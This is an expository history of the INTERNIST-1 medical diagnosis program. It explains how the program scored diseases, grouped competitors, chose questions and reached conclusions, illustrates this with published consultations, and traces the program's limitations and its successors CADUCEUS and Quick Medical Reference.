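The exact points may have mattered less than it seems. PIP used a quite different formula. It divided a disease's score by the highest score that disease could reach, then averaged the result with the share of the patient's findings that the disease explained. When Sherman applied both formulas to the same candidates, the correct disease ranked 1.9 on average with INTERNIST-1's formula and 1.8 with PIP's, and it usually came first with either. When he then gave every finding the same import, the correct disease fell one place in seven cases, rose one place in four and stayed where it was in the other 24.

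Sherman suggested that import made little difference because children with birth defects have many findings that no single diagnosis explains, so errors in the individual penalties average out. The result might not hold for internal medicine, where patients often have several diseases and an unexplained finding may be the first clue to another. But it agrees with the view of the program's designers, Miller and colleagues, who wrote that its behaviour came mainly from two other features, how it grouped competing diseases and how it chose among them.

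### Which diseases competed

A ranked list of diseases does not show which ones are alternatives. If a heart disease comes first and a brain disease second, the patient may well have both, and evidence for one is no reason to doubt the other. Myers said the program should compare apples with apples, or one heart disease with other heart diseases. The program grouped rival diseases by what each one explained in the particular patient.

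Two diseases were competitors if all the findings that one left unexplained were also unexplained by the other. In symbols, if U(A) is the set of findings that disease A leaves unexplained, then A and B competed when U(A) ⊆ U(B) or U(B) ⊆ U(A). One of the diseases then explained everything that the other did, so diagnosing both would explain no more findings than diagnosing that one alone. If each disease explained something that the other did not, the program assumed that the patient might have both.

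Suppose a patient has six findings, numbered 1 to 6, and disease A has the highest score.

| Disease | Explains | Leaves unexplained | Relation to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6 | Leader |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | Competitor |
| C | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | May coexist |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6 | May coexist |

Disease B competes with A because A explains everything that B does. Disease C may coexist with A, and together they account for all six findings. The program would therefore set C aside, and the problem area (the leader and its competitors) would contain only A and B.

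Pople compared the method to finding the overlap between lists. A doctor could list the possible causes of each of findings 1 to 4 and keep only the diseases that appear on all four lists. The partitioning rule, as the group called it, gave roughly the same result with much less computing. It also kept diseases such as B, which the overlap would exclude because B does not explain finding 4. This is useful if finding 4 is a mistake or has another cause.

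One weakness of the rule is that a single stray finding can remove a serious rival from the comparison. Disease D shares three of its four findings with A, and a doctor would probably regard them as rivals. But the rule treats them as diseases that might coexist, because D explains finding 5, which A does not, and A explains finding 4, which D does not. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that the program's groups would not always resemble those a clinician would form, though they called the rule "remarkably powerful yet simple".

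Each time the user entered new findings, the program recalculated the scores and formed the problem area again, possibly around a different top-scoring disease. It set aside any disease whose score fell too far below the highest, but brought it back if later findings raised its score.

### Why the lead mattered and not the score

The program accepted the leading diagnosis when it scored at least 90 points more than its nearest competitor, regardless of its absolute score. In the worked example, alcoholic hepatitis had 15 points, so the program would accept it if the nearest competitor had −75. Even with 200 points, it would not be accepted if a competitor had 150.

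Miller and colleagues chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease. Such a finding was therefore not quite enough by itself, but it usually lowered the competitor's score too. Suppose two competitors are tied and the patient turns out to have a finding that occurs only in the first. The first gains 80 points, and the second loses points for leaving the finding unexplained. If the finding has an import of 3, the penalty is 10 points, so the gap reaches exactly 90 and the diagnosis is settled. With an import of 1 or 2, the penalty is smaller and the program would need more evidence.

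A fixed passing score would have been hard to set because scores depend on how many findings the doctors have recorded. The right disease may score low early in an illness, and a wrong one may score high after dozens of tests. A disease's lead over its competitors is less sensitive to the number of findings, since the same findings count for or against all of them. Using the lead also permits diagnosis by elimination, which Pople considered one of the program's great strengths.

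Sherman's comparison gives the relative criterion some support. His version of PIP accepted a disease when its scores passed fixed thresholds, while his version of INTERNIST-1 required a sufficient lead over the disease's rivals. INTERNIST-1 reached the correct diagnosis for 34 of the 35 patients and no conclusion for the other. PIP reached the correct diagnosis for 30 patients and no conclusion for four. It accepted a wrong disease for two patients, one of whom was also among the 30 diagnosed correctly.

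The difference was not statistically significant, but the individual errors were consistent with the explanation. In both cases where PIP accepted a wrong disease, another candidate scored nearly the same, so a rule based on the lead over the next candidate would not have accepted either one. In three of the four cases where PIP reached no conclusion, the correct disease had the highest score, but missing or unrelated findings kept that score below the threshold.

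Both programs failed to diagnose the remaining patient, a child with thyroid dysgenesis, in which the thyroid gland does not develop normally. Both considered the right group of thyroid disorders but lacked the laboratory results needed to tell them apart. The child's doctor saw no need for those tests because the treatment was the same for all the disorders in the group. Neither program contained information about treatment, so neither could determine that the remaining uncertainty was harmless.

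With a relative criterion, the best of several poor matches can win. This matters most when the true disease is missing from the problem area, either because the partitioning rule left it out or because it has no profile. Programs based on Bayes' rule had a similar fault. INTERNIST-1 was less prone to it because it could put off a decision and could still investigate any important findings that a wrong diagnosis failed to explain.

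Published descriptions differ on what happened when the leader had no competitors. According to Miller and colleagues, the program concluded the diagnosis immediately. Pople and Sherman wrote that it kept asking questions until the lead was large enough. They probably meant different things by "competitor". Pople and Sherman counted only diseases whose scores were close to the leader's, so the leader could be alone in its group and still have a rival a little further behind. Miller and colleagues also counted rivals more than 45 points behind.

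### Looking for the next disease

After the program concluded a diagnosis, it removed every finding that the disease could explain. It then rescored the candidates on the remaining findings, formed a new problem area and looked for another diagnosis. In the six-finding example, concluding A removes findings 1 to 4. Disease B then has no findings left to explain, while C explains both remaining findings and now has the highest score. This let the program diagnose several diseases without storing every possible combination of them.

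INTERNIST-1 removed the findings that a diagnosis explained, which kept a rejected competitor from returning as a second diagnosis. PIP left them in place, and Sherman predicted that it would then have to rule out many diseases whose findings had already been explained. But he considered both methods too simple. INTERNIST-1 in effect assumed that each finding had only one cause. If two diseases caused jaundice, the program attributed it entirely to the first one diagnosed and had to recognise the second from the remaining findings.

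Links between diseases partly made up for this. Once the program had concluded alcoholic hepatitis, the form of cirrhosis that often follows it would receive 60 bonus points, based on the frequency numbers in the printed profile. Hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, would receive 40, as many as it would earn from a finding for which it is the overwhelming cause. The largest possible bonus, 100 points, is more than the lead a disease needed for the program to conclude it.

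Myers defended the bonuses by arguing that good clinicians also prefer related diagnoses to unrelated ones, provided there is enough evidence for each. He said the bonuses rose non-linearly with the strength of the link, but the 1982 formula just multiplies that strength by 20. The group may have changed the scale later.

Miller and colleagues published a run of the program from May 1981 that shows the whole sequence. The patient, from a clinicopathological conference printed in 1969, was a woman over 55 with jaundice, an enlarged liver, fluid in the abdomen, stiff joints and chest pain when she breathed. The user entered 50 findings that she had and 15 that she did not. She had no history of alcoholism and no fever, and each absence would have taken 15 points off the score for alcoholic hepatitis.

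The program first formed a problem area of two liver diseases: chronic active hepatitis, a lasting inflammation of the liver, and primary biliary cirrhosis, which destroys the small bile ducts. It listed 24 findings that chronic active hepatitis explained and 15 that it did not. After asking a few questions, the program concluded that the patient had chronic active hepatitis.

The program then used her weight gain, swollen abdomen and the laboratory results on the abdominal fluid to conclude transudative ascites, a build-up of low-protein fluid that liver disease can cause. Next it considered findings that included a flapping tremor of the hands and raised ammonia in the blood, and it concluded hepatic encephalopathy. Both of these later diagnoses had received bonus points for their links to chronic active hepatitis. The group stopped the run there because the program had found all the relevant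 major diagnoses. Otherwise it would have looked next for causes of her arthritis and the inflammation around her lungs.

The program could make any number of diagnoses, and Myers recalled a case in which it correctly made eleven. But each diagnosis depended on the earlier ones, because they determined which findings remained and which diseases received a bonus. The program could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it, so an early mistake could distort the diagnoses that followed.

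## How the program chose its questions and when it stopped

When no disease had the 90-point lead required for a diagnosis, INTERNIST-1 asked the user for more findings. It chose its questions based on how many diseases still had scores close to the highest.

### The questioning modes

Miller and colleagues described three modes of questioning: pursuing, ruling out and discriminating. Sherman also described a fallback called "narrow". After each scoring, the program counted the leading disease and any others in the problem area within 45 points of it, then chose a mode based on that count.

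| Mode | When the program used it | What it asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing | The runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind | Findings that strongly suggest the leader |
| Discriminating | Two to four diseases were within 45 points | Findings that favour one of the top two diseases over the other |
| Ruling out | Five or more diseases were within 45 points | Findings that are common in the diseases on the list |
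| Narrow | The list was long, but no useful questions about history or examination remained | The same as in discriminating mode, including laboratory tests |

In pursuing mode, the leading diagnosis needed at most 44 more points for the program to accept it. A positive finding with an evoking strength of 4 added 40 points and one with a strength of 5 added 80, so one or two positive answers could be enough. The program therefore asked about findings that are rarely caused by any other disease.

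When the list of possible diseases was long, the program looked for negative answers. If most patients with a disease had a certain finding and this patient did not, the disease lost 15 or 30 points, and a few such answers could put it more than 45 points behind the leading disease. A positive answer to the same question might add only 1 or 4 points.

In discriminating mode, the program compared only the top two diseases. According to Sherman, the best question was about a finding that had a high import and a high evoking strength for one disease but was missing from the other's profile. If the two diseases were tied, such a finding, with an evoking strength of 4 and an import of 4, put the first disease 60 points ahead, and the program moved to pursuing mode unless another disease was close.

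The program usually asked first about a category, such as appetite and weight, and the user could enter any findings from that category or others. If the user had nothing to add, the program asked about the specific finding that had led it to the category, such as a weight loss of more than 10 per cent. Miller and colleagues explained why it started with the category, using the example of a comparison between two liver diseases. A low cholesterol level would have favoured one disease and a high level the other, so a general question about fats in the blood covered both.

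The user could answer a specific question with "yes", "no" or "N/A", for not available. "No" took points away from every disease in which the finding was expected, while "N/A" did not change the scores. A user who typed "no" for a test that nobody had done would therefore have given the program false evidence.

The program asked several questions before it scored the diseases again. In his comments on a printed consultation, *Internist-I transcript*, Pople (1982) explained that forming a new problem area took too long to do after every answer. The program therefore sometimes kept asking questions after it had the answer it needed.

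### From the patient's history to a biopsy

The knowledge base labelled each finding as an item of history, a symptom, a sign or one of three grades of laboratory result, graded by the increasing cost and danger of the test. The program asked about these types in order, moving to the next only when it had no useful questions left about the current one.

This order often differed from the one the scores would have given. A program that always chose the question with the greatest effect on the score would have asked for a liver biopsy almost as soon as alcoholic hepatitis became a possible diagnosis. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that invasive tests often distinguish best between diseases, but they had the program finish its questions about the history and examination first.

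The mode also limited what the program could ask about. In ruling-out mode it asked only about history and examination. In discriminating mode it could also ask about costlier tests, and in pursuing mode it could ask about any test, including a biopsy. Sherman argued that costly tests make little sense while each disease is still improbable. Pople gave a second reason, that in complex cases the program often began with the wrong problem area. Without these limits, it would have asked for expensive tests to investigate a problem the patient did not have.

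According to Pople, expert doctors behave in much the same way. When they order a costly or dangerous test, they often have a good idea of the result and mainly want to confirm it. He also observed that the cost of information is a poor guide to its value, since a simple question can sometimes provide important missing information.

Narrow mode let the program continue when the list was still long but the useful questions about history and examination had run out. The program then considered only the top two diseases and used the discriminating strategy, which allowed it to ask about laboratory tests. Pople called this restriction arbitrary, and the third disease might have been only a few points behind the second. The restriction did limited harm because the program scored all the candidates again after the next round.

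These rules accounted for the burden a test would place on the patient but not the harm of missing a disease. None of the published scores measured how dangerous or treatable a disease was. A doctor considering two equally likely diagnoses will often check first for the one that could kill the patient within hours, but INTERNIST-1 had no basis for doing so.

### Questions that prepared for other questions

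Some of the program's questions seem unrelated to the diseases it was considering. They came from the properties, which are stored facts about how findings relate to one another. According to Masarie and colleagues, the properties substantially influenced the program's behaviour.

In Pople's consultation, for example, the program asked whether a surgeon had removed the patient's spleen, and then whether the spleen was enlarged. Without the first question, a "no" to the second could have counted against diseases that enlarge the spleen only because the patient no longer had one.

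A less obvious example comes from Case 30-1969, Miller and colleagues' published run on the woman with jaundice and fluid in the abdomen. The program was distinguishing between two liver diseases when it asked twice about urea in the blood, a measure of kidney function. These questions were prerequisites for one about urobilinogen, a pigment in the urine that liver disease can affect. The urobilinogen measurement may be unreliable when urea is very high, so the program first had to rule out very high urea.

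### The leptospirosis consultation

Pople's consultation was about a man between 26 and 55 admitted to a hospital with a severe fever. The hospital's doctors had already diagnosed him with systemic leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals and that can damage the liver and kidneys. Pople chose the case because it illustrated many features of the program, though he did not consider it especially hard.

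The user entered 25 findings. The man had a fever, muscle pain, vomiting, diarrhoea, weak legs and low blood pressure. His liver was slightly enlarged, and he had jaundice and pale stools. He was passing little urine, and his blood urea and creatinine were high, which suggested that his kidneys were failing. He also had a history of alcoholism, with the red palms and spider angiomata that often accompany chronic liver disease. He had been in contact with rabbits or other small mammals.

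Pople thought most experienced physicians would very likely have connected the patient's contact with animals to an illness of several organs and considered leptospirosis from the start. INTERNIST-1 instead began with five liver diseases, with chronic active hepatitis ranked first. That disease did not explain the contact with animals, so the program temporarily set aside the most telling clue, along with the weak legs and the kidney tests.

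With five diseases to consider, the program was in ruling-out mode. It asked whether the man had a history of intermittent jaundice and whether he had lost more than 10 per cent of his weight. Both answers were no. When the program scored the diseases again, infectious mononucleosis had replaced one form of cirrhosis on the list. Pople pointed out that cirrhosis was still possible, but its score had fallen too far behind for the program to display it.

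The program then asked about four kinds of abdominal pain: pain all over the abdomen, pain in the upper middle, pain in the upper right, and steady rather than cramping pain. The man had none of them. All the liver diseases lost points, and systemic leptospirosis now ranked first. The only other disease on the new list was chronic systemic sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can affect many organs. The program now listed the contact with animals among the findings that leptospirosis explained, and jaundice among those to disregard.

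The program was right to change direction, but its reason was rather weak. The printed profile of alcoholic hepatitis lists three of these four kinds of pain, with frequencies of 2, 2 and 3. Their absence would have lowered the disease's score by 4, 4 and 7 points, or 15 in all. The program was counting one fact, that the man's abdomen did not hurt, several times. In a patient with painless hepatitis, the same questions would have pushed the correct disease down the list.

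Two diseases remained, so the program switched to discriminating mode. It asked about vomiting blood, coughing up blood, shaking chills, paralysis of both sides of the face and an enlarged spleen. It also asked whether a chest X-ray showed swollen lymph nodes at the roots of both lungs. The man had only the chills. Pople wrote that this answer was enough to separate the two diseases. The negative answers about facial paralysis and swollen lymph nodes probably also helped, since both are signs of sarcoidosis.

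No other diagnosis was now close to leptospirosis, and the program began to pursue it. It first asked about an agglutination test, which detects antibodies to the bacteria in the patient's blood. A positive result settled the diagnosis, but the program still asked whether laboratories had grown the bacteria from the man's blood or urine, because those questions belonged to the same group. Neither result was available, and the program then concluded that he had systemic leptospirosis.

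### The liver and kidneys of the same patient

The knowledge base had separate entries for leptospirosis of the liver and of the kidneys, so the program still had findings to explain, including the jaundice, pale stools, enlarged liver and marks on the skin.

The new list had seven liver diseases, with cirrhosis first and leptospirosis of the liver second. Leptospirosis had not appeared on either earlier list of liver diseases, but it now received bonus points for its link to the diagnosis the program had just made. The program went back to ruling out diseases and asked nine specific questions. The most useful answer was that the illness had begun abruptly, which counted against the chronic liver diseases. That left leptospirosis of the liver and a blockage of a large bile duct.

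The program next asked for the levels of certain liver enzymes, which were high, and acute viral hepatitis replaced the blocked duct as the main rival. The list was again long enough for ruling-out mode, but the only helpful questions left required laboratory tests, so the program switched to narrow mode and compared only the top two diseases. After questions about blood tests, abdominal pain and past transfusions, it concluded that the patient had leptospirosis of the liver.

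One of those answers contradicted an earlier entry. The user had first reported a white blood cell count between 14,000 and 30,000 and now reported one above 30,000. Both could have been correct on different days, but the program kept no record of when a finding occurred and accepted both.

Finally, the program considered the kidneys. It listed six possible diseases, with leptospirosis of the kidneys at the top, and asked at least twenty more questions. The list hardly changed, and the program had reached no conclusion when the session ended.

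A doctor who knew that the man had leptospirosis would probably have blamed it for the kidney failure too. INTERNIST-1 ranked that explanation first, but not far enough ahead of the others. One reason may be that the program's profile of leptospirosis of the kidneys left out high urea. The program listed the man's high creatinine as explained by the disease but his high urea as unexplained, although kidney failure usually raises both. Any competing diagnosis whose profile included high urea would have gained on leptospirosis. The spider angiomata also remained unexplained, though the man's drinking may have caused them.

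The program still reached the correct diagnosis after the false start. Pople reported that this was typical, because the program formed the problem area again after each round. The main drawback was that false starts lengthened consultations, which already took 60 to 90 minutes by Miller's estimate.

### How the program ended its questioning

When the program ran out of useful questions before any disease had a sufficient lead, it deferred the decision unless it was in pursuing mode. In that mode, it relaxed the requirement and accepted the leading disease as a diagnosis.

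The program used the relaxed rule in Case 30-1969. It began in discriminating mode and asked about cholesterol, fatty deposits in the skin, abnormal red blood cells and the kidney and liver tests described above. Every answer was negative or unavailable, and the program diagnosed chronic active hepatitis. Miller and colleagues thought it had probably been close to this diagnosis before it asked any questions.

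The links from that diagnosis then led the program to ascites and hepatic encephalopathy. It concluded ascites with no further questions shown in the published transcript, which is abridged, and began to pursue hepatic encephalopathy. The next useful evidence was the level of glutamine in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, so the program first asked whether doctors had taken a sample. They had not, and no other helpful questions remained, so the program concluded hepatic encephalopathy although its lead was below 90 points.

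The program displayed this conclusion in the same way as one that met the full requirement, so a user could not tell from the wording that it had applied a lower standard.

When the program deferred a decision, it displayed the competing diseases in order of score, with a message that it could not choose among them. It then set aside the findings they explained, on the assumption that one of the listed diseases was correct, and moved on to another problem. Pople wrote that solving the second problem often helped with the first. Suppose the leading disease in a deferred problem is 30 points ahead of its rival, and the program then diagnoses another disease whose profile contains a link to the leader with a frequency of 3. The link adds 60 points to the leader's score, so its lead grows to 90 if the rival receives no bonus.

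Deferring also let the program give a useful answer without claiming certainty. A doctor who received a short, ranked list could decide whether another test was worthwhile, or whether the listed diseases all called for the same treatment.

The consultation ended when every remaining finding had an import of 2 or less. This rule spared the user a search for the causes of trivial findings, but it also kept the program from looking for an illness that had so far produced only minor complaints.

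## What INTERNIST-1 could not represent, and the programs that followed

Most of INTERNIST-1's faults came from two simplifications that had made the program workable. It linked findings directly to diseases, with few intermediate causes, and it dealt with one problem area at a time. Miller and colleagues analysed the program's errors in their 1982 test on 19 published cases, in which it missed 18 of the 43 major diagnoses. Some errors came from mistakes in the disease profiles, such as a missing finding or a wrong number, which an editor could correct. The others would have recurred however carefully the volunteers filled in the profiles.

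### Findings attributed to the wrong cause

The program's most common fault in the test was attributing a finding to the wrong cause, which it did six times. Once it reached a diagnosis, it treated every finding in that disease's profile as explained, whether or not the disease had caused it.

In Case 17-1969, the program attributed the patient's low blood potassium to hepatic encephalopathy, the brain disturbance that liver failure causes. Low potassium was in the disease's profile because it helps bring on encephalopathy, but the profile did not mark it as a cause rather than a result. The program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. It could not, because once a finding had been explained, the program no longer used it to suggest or score new diseases.

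Pople described a related error, which arose when a disease could cause a finding only through another condition. The profile of one form of portal hypertension, or high pressure in the veins leading to the liver, included both vomiting of blood and oesophageal varices, which are swollen veins in the gullet. Portal hypertension accounts for the vomited blood only if the patient has varices that can bleed. INTERNIST-1 did not check for them, so it could attribute bleeding from a stomach ulcer, which is not unusual in people with cirrhosis, to portal hypertension and then never look for the ulcer. Portal hypertension also gained points for the vomited blood before the program reached a conclusion, so the same flaw could contribute to a wrong diagnosis.

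### One disturbance counted several times

The program scored each finding as if it were independent of the others. When people have too much conjugated bilirubin, a yellow pigment processed by the liver, in their blood, they usually have bilirubin in their urine as well. In the printed profile of alcoholic hepatitis, each of these two findings has an evoking strength of 2, so together they add 20 points. Jaundice and dark urine, which the same pigment causes, add 4 points each. The woman with liver disease in Case 30-1969 had all four findings, so a single disturbance added 28 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, more than the 20 points for the most specific biopsy finding in the profile.

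Other liver diseases gained from the same findings, so scoring related findings separately did not always favour the wrong disease. According to Miller and colleagues, it gave too much weight to the most common explanation. Suppose two related findings each have an evoking strength of 3 for a common disease and 1 for a rare one. The first finding puts the common disease 16 points ahead, and the second doubles the lead to 32, although it provides almost no new evidence.

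### Anatomy, time and severity

INTERNIST-1 had no model of where organs lie. In Case 23-1969, something was pressing on the patient's stomach. The program could not tell whether the pressure came from a swollen pancreas or a swollen liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Pople's first program had contained facts about the positions of organs, but the group lost them when it abandoned that program's slow causal searches. Miller later gave a more general example from neurology, where doctors usually work out which part of the nervous system is damaged before they consider the cause.

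The program also reduced the history of an illness to one list of findings. Miller compared two patients. The first has appendicitis, with pain near the navel that moves to the right lower abdomen after several hours, followed by a fever. The second has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, with long-standing fever and pain in the right lower abdomen and, later, pain near the navel. A doctor would distinguish them at once by the order and speed of events. In INTERNIST-1, their entries would differ only in whether the pain was recorded as "abdomen pain acute" or "abdomen pain chronic".

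The group could have added a separate finding for each order of events, but an average profile of 85 findings contains 3,570 pairs. Those additions still would not have covered illnesses that change character as they progress. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits noted in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that programs of this type could not follow such changes, or account for how earlier treatment or one disease affects the signs of another.

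Two of INTERNIST-1's failures in the 1982 test occurred because it handled severity poorly. In one, the program gave too little weight to how low a patient's potassium was. In the other, it misjudged how badly disseminated vasculitis (widespread inflammation of the blood vessels) had affected an organ system. The knowledge base could express some degrees of severity as separate findings, such as a slightly, moderately or massively enlarged liver, but it had no general way to record that a disease was mild in one patient and advanced in another.

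### One problem at a time

Working on one problem area at a time let the program ignore false leads and diagnose several diseases in turn. But it also caused what Miller and colleagues called "tunnel vision", because links between diseases in different problem areas had no effect until the program had diagnosed one of the diseases.

Suppose the leading heart disease and the leading lung disease are each 40 points ahead of their nearest rivals, and the knowledge base links each to the other with a frequency of 3. A doctor would notice that each diagnosis makes the other more likely. If INTERNIST-1 concluded either one, the other would gain 60 bonus points, enough for the program to conclude it too. But neither lead is large enough for the program to conclude the first, so if it had no more useful questions to ask, it would defer both.

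INTERNIST-1 also could not withdraw a diagnosis once it had made one, whatever new findings arrived. It marked new findings as explained if they appeared in the profile of a disease it had already diagnosed. The program usually corrected a false start before it reached a conclusion, but Pople noted that nothing in its logic guaranteed this.

A problem area existed only within the case in which the program formed it. A clinician might recognise one as obstructive jaundice and know how to investigate it, but the program had no name for such an area and so nowhere to store advice about it.

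Miller and colleagues acknowledged that INTERNIST-1 could not explain its "thinking". It could list the findings that supported a diagnosis, but it had few stored causes from which to construct a reason. Schwartz and colleagues thought this alone made such a program unsuitable as a consultant, because the doctor responsible for the patient has to be able to judge the advice.

### CADUCEUS

Pople had been designing a successor since the 1970s. He first called it INTERNIST-II. He later renamed it CADUCEUS, after the snake-entwined staff used as a medical emblem, partly because an agency claimed a prior right to the old name. The new design put states of the body back between diseases and findings.

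In Pople's example, the immediate cause of jaundice is either too much conjugated bilirubin in the blood or too much of the unconjugated form, which the liver has not yet processed. Eight diseases in the example can cause these two states. A blood test can usually show which form is in excess. If it is the conjugated form, routine enzyme tests may then show whether bile is failing to flow or the liver cells are failing to work. The program could narrow the list with cheap tests and leave procedures such as a biopsy until only a few diseases remained.

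This would have corrected several faults. A disease could explain a finding only if the patient had the state through which the disease causes it, so portal hypertension could not explain vomited blood in a patient without varices. Miller and colleagues proposed a state called "abnormal bilirubin metabolism and transport" to prevent double counting. Bilirubin in the blood and in the urine would both be evidence for this state, and only the state would add to a disease's score.

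But the first Pittsburgh program had also searched a network of causes, and it had been too slow to use. The slow part was finding a common cause for several findings. Even in Pople's simplified network, pallor and jaundice were as many as five steps from the diseases that could cause both. He expected a complete network to need a dozen steps or more, with the number of possible paths multiplying at each step.

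His solution was a shortcut that he called a planning link. CADUCEUS would first classify each disease in every way that applied, avoiding the rigid hierarchy that had failed in INTERNIST-1. Viral hepatitis, for example, would be both an inflammation of the liver cells and a viral infection. Within each branch, a planning link led from a finding straight to the narrowest category that contained all its possible causes there. If links from two findings met at the same category, the program would propose a common cause, and only then search the detailed network for a path connecting the findings.

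Pople illustrated the method with a patient who is pale and jaundiced, vomits blood and has swollen veins radiating from the navel:

1. The swollen veins establish that the patient has portal hypertension, though not what caused it.
2. Planning links from the portal hypertension, the jaundice, the pallor and the bleeding all lead to diseases of the liver and bile ducts, so the program proposes that one such disease explains everything.
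3. The detailed network supplies a possible path. Scarring of the liver causes both the jaundice and the portal hypertension, which produces varices. The varices bleed, and the loss of blood sends the patient into shock, which causes the pallor.
4. Nobody has yet confirmed the varices or the shock, so the program marks them as suppositions to check.
5. If a doctor looks into the gullet and finds no varices, the program abandons every explanation that depends on them. It returns to those in which the bleeding has a separate cause.

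The last step required the program to keep several explanations of the whole illness available at once, which INTERNIST-1 could not do. Pople estimated that twenty partial descriptions of an illness could combine in more than a trillion ways, so the program would examine the most promising combinations first, mainly by giving priority to explanations that left the fewest separate problems. It could show the doctor the main alternatives side by side, with what fitted and what did not, and point out weaknesses in an explanation that the doctor proposed.

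### Why CADUCEUS stalled

CADUCEUS needed a new knowledge base. Pople had hoped that a program could convert INTERNIST-1's profiles automatically, but this was not possible. CADUCEUS relied on connections between findings and types of disease, and INTERNIST-1's strict hierarchy had obscured them by scattering related diseases among different categories. The profiles also lacked causal detail, which only people with medical expertise could restore.

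Myers took on some of this work and soon became frustrated. According to Miller, medical articles varied greatly in how they described the findings of an illness. They had no common format for reporting the illness's severity or its course over time, and few published series of patients tried to record either. Myers, who was born in 1914, eventually remarked that he had given a person-decade to the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base and did not have another person-century left in his lifetime.

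The century was a figure of speech, and more staff could have shared the work, but they would not have solved the problem of evidence. If CADUCEUS had kept the rule that two separate groups must have reported each finding, it would have needed facts about timing and severity that hardly anyone had published. Otherwise it would have had to rely on experts' opinions about the mechanisms of disease, the kind of knowledge that Miller thought too disputed and changeable to maintain.

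Speed was also a concern for programs of this type. Schwartz and colleagues wrote in 1987 that a program that explored every case in causal detail was impractically slow even on the fastest computers of the time. They described a strategy that used simple associations first and detailed causes only when the associations failed. They still believed that only causal reasoning could cope with the many forms a disease may take. So researchers still saw a strong case for CADUCEUS's approach, even though the Pittsburgh group could not supply the knowledge it required.

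### Quick Medical Reference

By the mid-1980s the project had split in two. Pople worked on new methods of reasoning, while Miller and Myers kept the knowledge base as it was and gave doctors new ways to use it.

Their program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), grew out of the monthly printouts that Miller had been making for Myers. When personal computers became available, Miller copied the knowledge base onto one and wrote programs that let Myers search and sort it. More powerful machines later allowed him to add diagnostic functions. Fred Masarie, a physician who had left surgical training for medical computing, joined soon after the work began and became an equal partner in writing the program.

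A full INTERNIST-1 consultation took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes. Much of this went on translating the case into the program's standard terms and typing it in, and the doctor then had to follow the program through its questions. The doctor also needed an account on the shared computer at Stanford, which depended on a federal research grant. QMR ran on a desktop computer and could answer many questions in seconds or a few minutes. Miller described three levels of help:

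| Level | What QMR did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic textbook | Displayed part of the knowledge base, sorted to suit the question | Which diseases have findings that closely resemble those of acute gout? |
| Intermediate consultant | Combined several items from the knowledge base | Which disease, or set of related diseases, best fits a few puzzling findings? |
| Full consultant | Analysed a whole case in the manner of INTERNIST-1 | Which diseases does this patient have? |

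Miller gave an example of the intermediate level. A doctor enters four findings: fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood. QMR quickly returns 135 ranked possibilities. The first is subacute bacterial endocarditis, a slowly developing infection of the heart's lining. Another is acute lymphocytic leukaemia. A third entry combines rheumatoid arthritis with two of its complications, Felty's syndrome (an enlarged spleen with a low white cell count) and the anaemia of chronic disease. An entry can therefore be a single disease or a group of related ones, and the doctor does not have to enter the whole case to get the list.

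No doctor could investigate 135 possibilities, and Schwartz and colleagues observed that lists generated from the INTERNIST-1 data were usually too long to narrow a diagnosis much. They valued the lists as a checklist that helped a doctor avoid overlooking a disease, which was close to one of Myers's original aims for the project. The doctor still had to decide which entries deserved attention.

Other functions started from a diagnosis instead of findings. A doctor could enter a suspected disease, and QMR would list the patient's findings that the disease explained, the expected findings that were absent, and further findings worth checking. For a patient with a known disease, it could list findings that might reveal complications, such as damage to the eyes, kidneys or coronary arteries in diabetes. QMR could also generate imaginary patients for students to diagnose.

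QMR fixed none of the faults in the profiles, which still lacked causes and a proper record of time and still kept related findings separate. The doctor now had to compensate for these faults, for example by seeing from the patient's history that the pain near the navel had come first, or by recognising that two abnormal tests reflected the same disturbance. The faults were therefore less harmful for a doctor who noticed them.

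### The case against the "Greek Oracle"

Miller and Masarie (1990) defended this change in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. They argued that early diagnostic programs, including their own work on INTERNIST-1, had followed too ambitious a model, in which the doctor presents a case, the program takes over the reasoning, and the doctor receives a diagnosis. They thought this helped to explain why so few doctors accepted such programs.

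The main reason, according to Miller's later history of the project, is that a doctor who cannot solve a difficult case has seldom lost all ability to diagnose, and may need only a reminder of what else causes a certain sign or a check on a favoured theory. An hour-long consultation is a poor way to get either. Miller also held that the doctor is the most important part of computer-assisted diagnosis, because doctors discover and describe the patient's problems, and a program can use only what someone has entered.

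Pople had argued that the hardest cases are those in which the doctor has misunderstood the problem, which suggests an objection to QMR. A doctor who has settled on the wrong organ may choose the wrong four findings to enter, or ask the program to assess the wrong disease. INTERNIST-1 took in the whole case and formed its own problem areas, so it could in principle correct such a mistake. QMR reduced the danger by keeping a full consultation as its third level, but the doctor had to suspect that the consultation was needed and be willing to spend the time.

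The two sides were closer than the word "demise" implies. Pople also wanted doctors to be able to challenge the program and submit their own explanations for criticism, as they would with a colleague. They disagreed about whether useful criticism required a causal model of the illness or only well-researched lists of findings. Miller and Masarie had the advantage of a working program, but they also had a stake in its success. Masarie left the university in 1990 to form a company that sold QMR, and Miller received royalties, most of which he gave to charity.

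Wolfram (1994), in *An Appraisal of INTERNIST-I*, independently reached a similar view, judging the knowledge base to be the project's main result. Other researchers had by then reused it, including the developers of a probabilistic version called QMR-DT. Of the programs built on the knowledge base, Wolfram expected QMR to be the most successful in the near future when doctors used it at the simplest of its three levels, as an electronic textbook.

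### The sale and withdrawal of QMR

The decision to sell QMR was partly financial. Miller explained that agencies such as the NIH pay for new ideas and stop supporting a project once it consists mainly of improving and maintaining a finished program. First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst publishing group, bought Masarie's company within a year or two of its founding. The University of Pittsburgh kept the rights to the knowledge base and programs and licensed the company to market them.

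The group had already learned how hard QMR was to teach. Before the sale, it gave free copies to doctors who attended a tutorial, held over three half-days, at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. The doctors expected functions that QMR lacked and had not imagined some of the ones it offered. Even very capable doctors could not use it productively after an hour's lecture and demonstration. To learn it, they had to sit at the computer and work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them.

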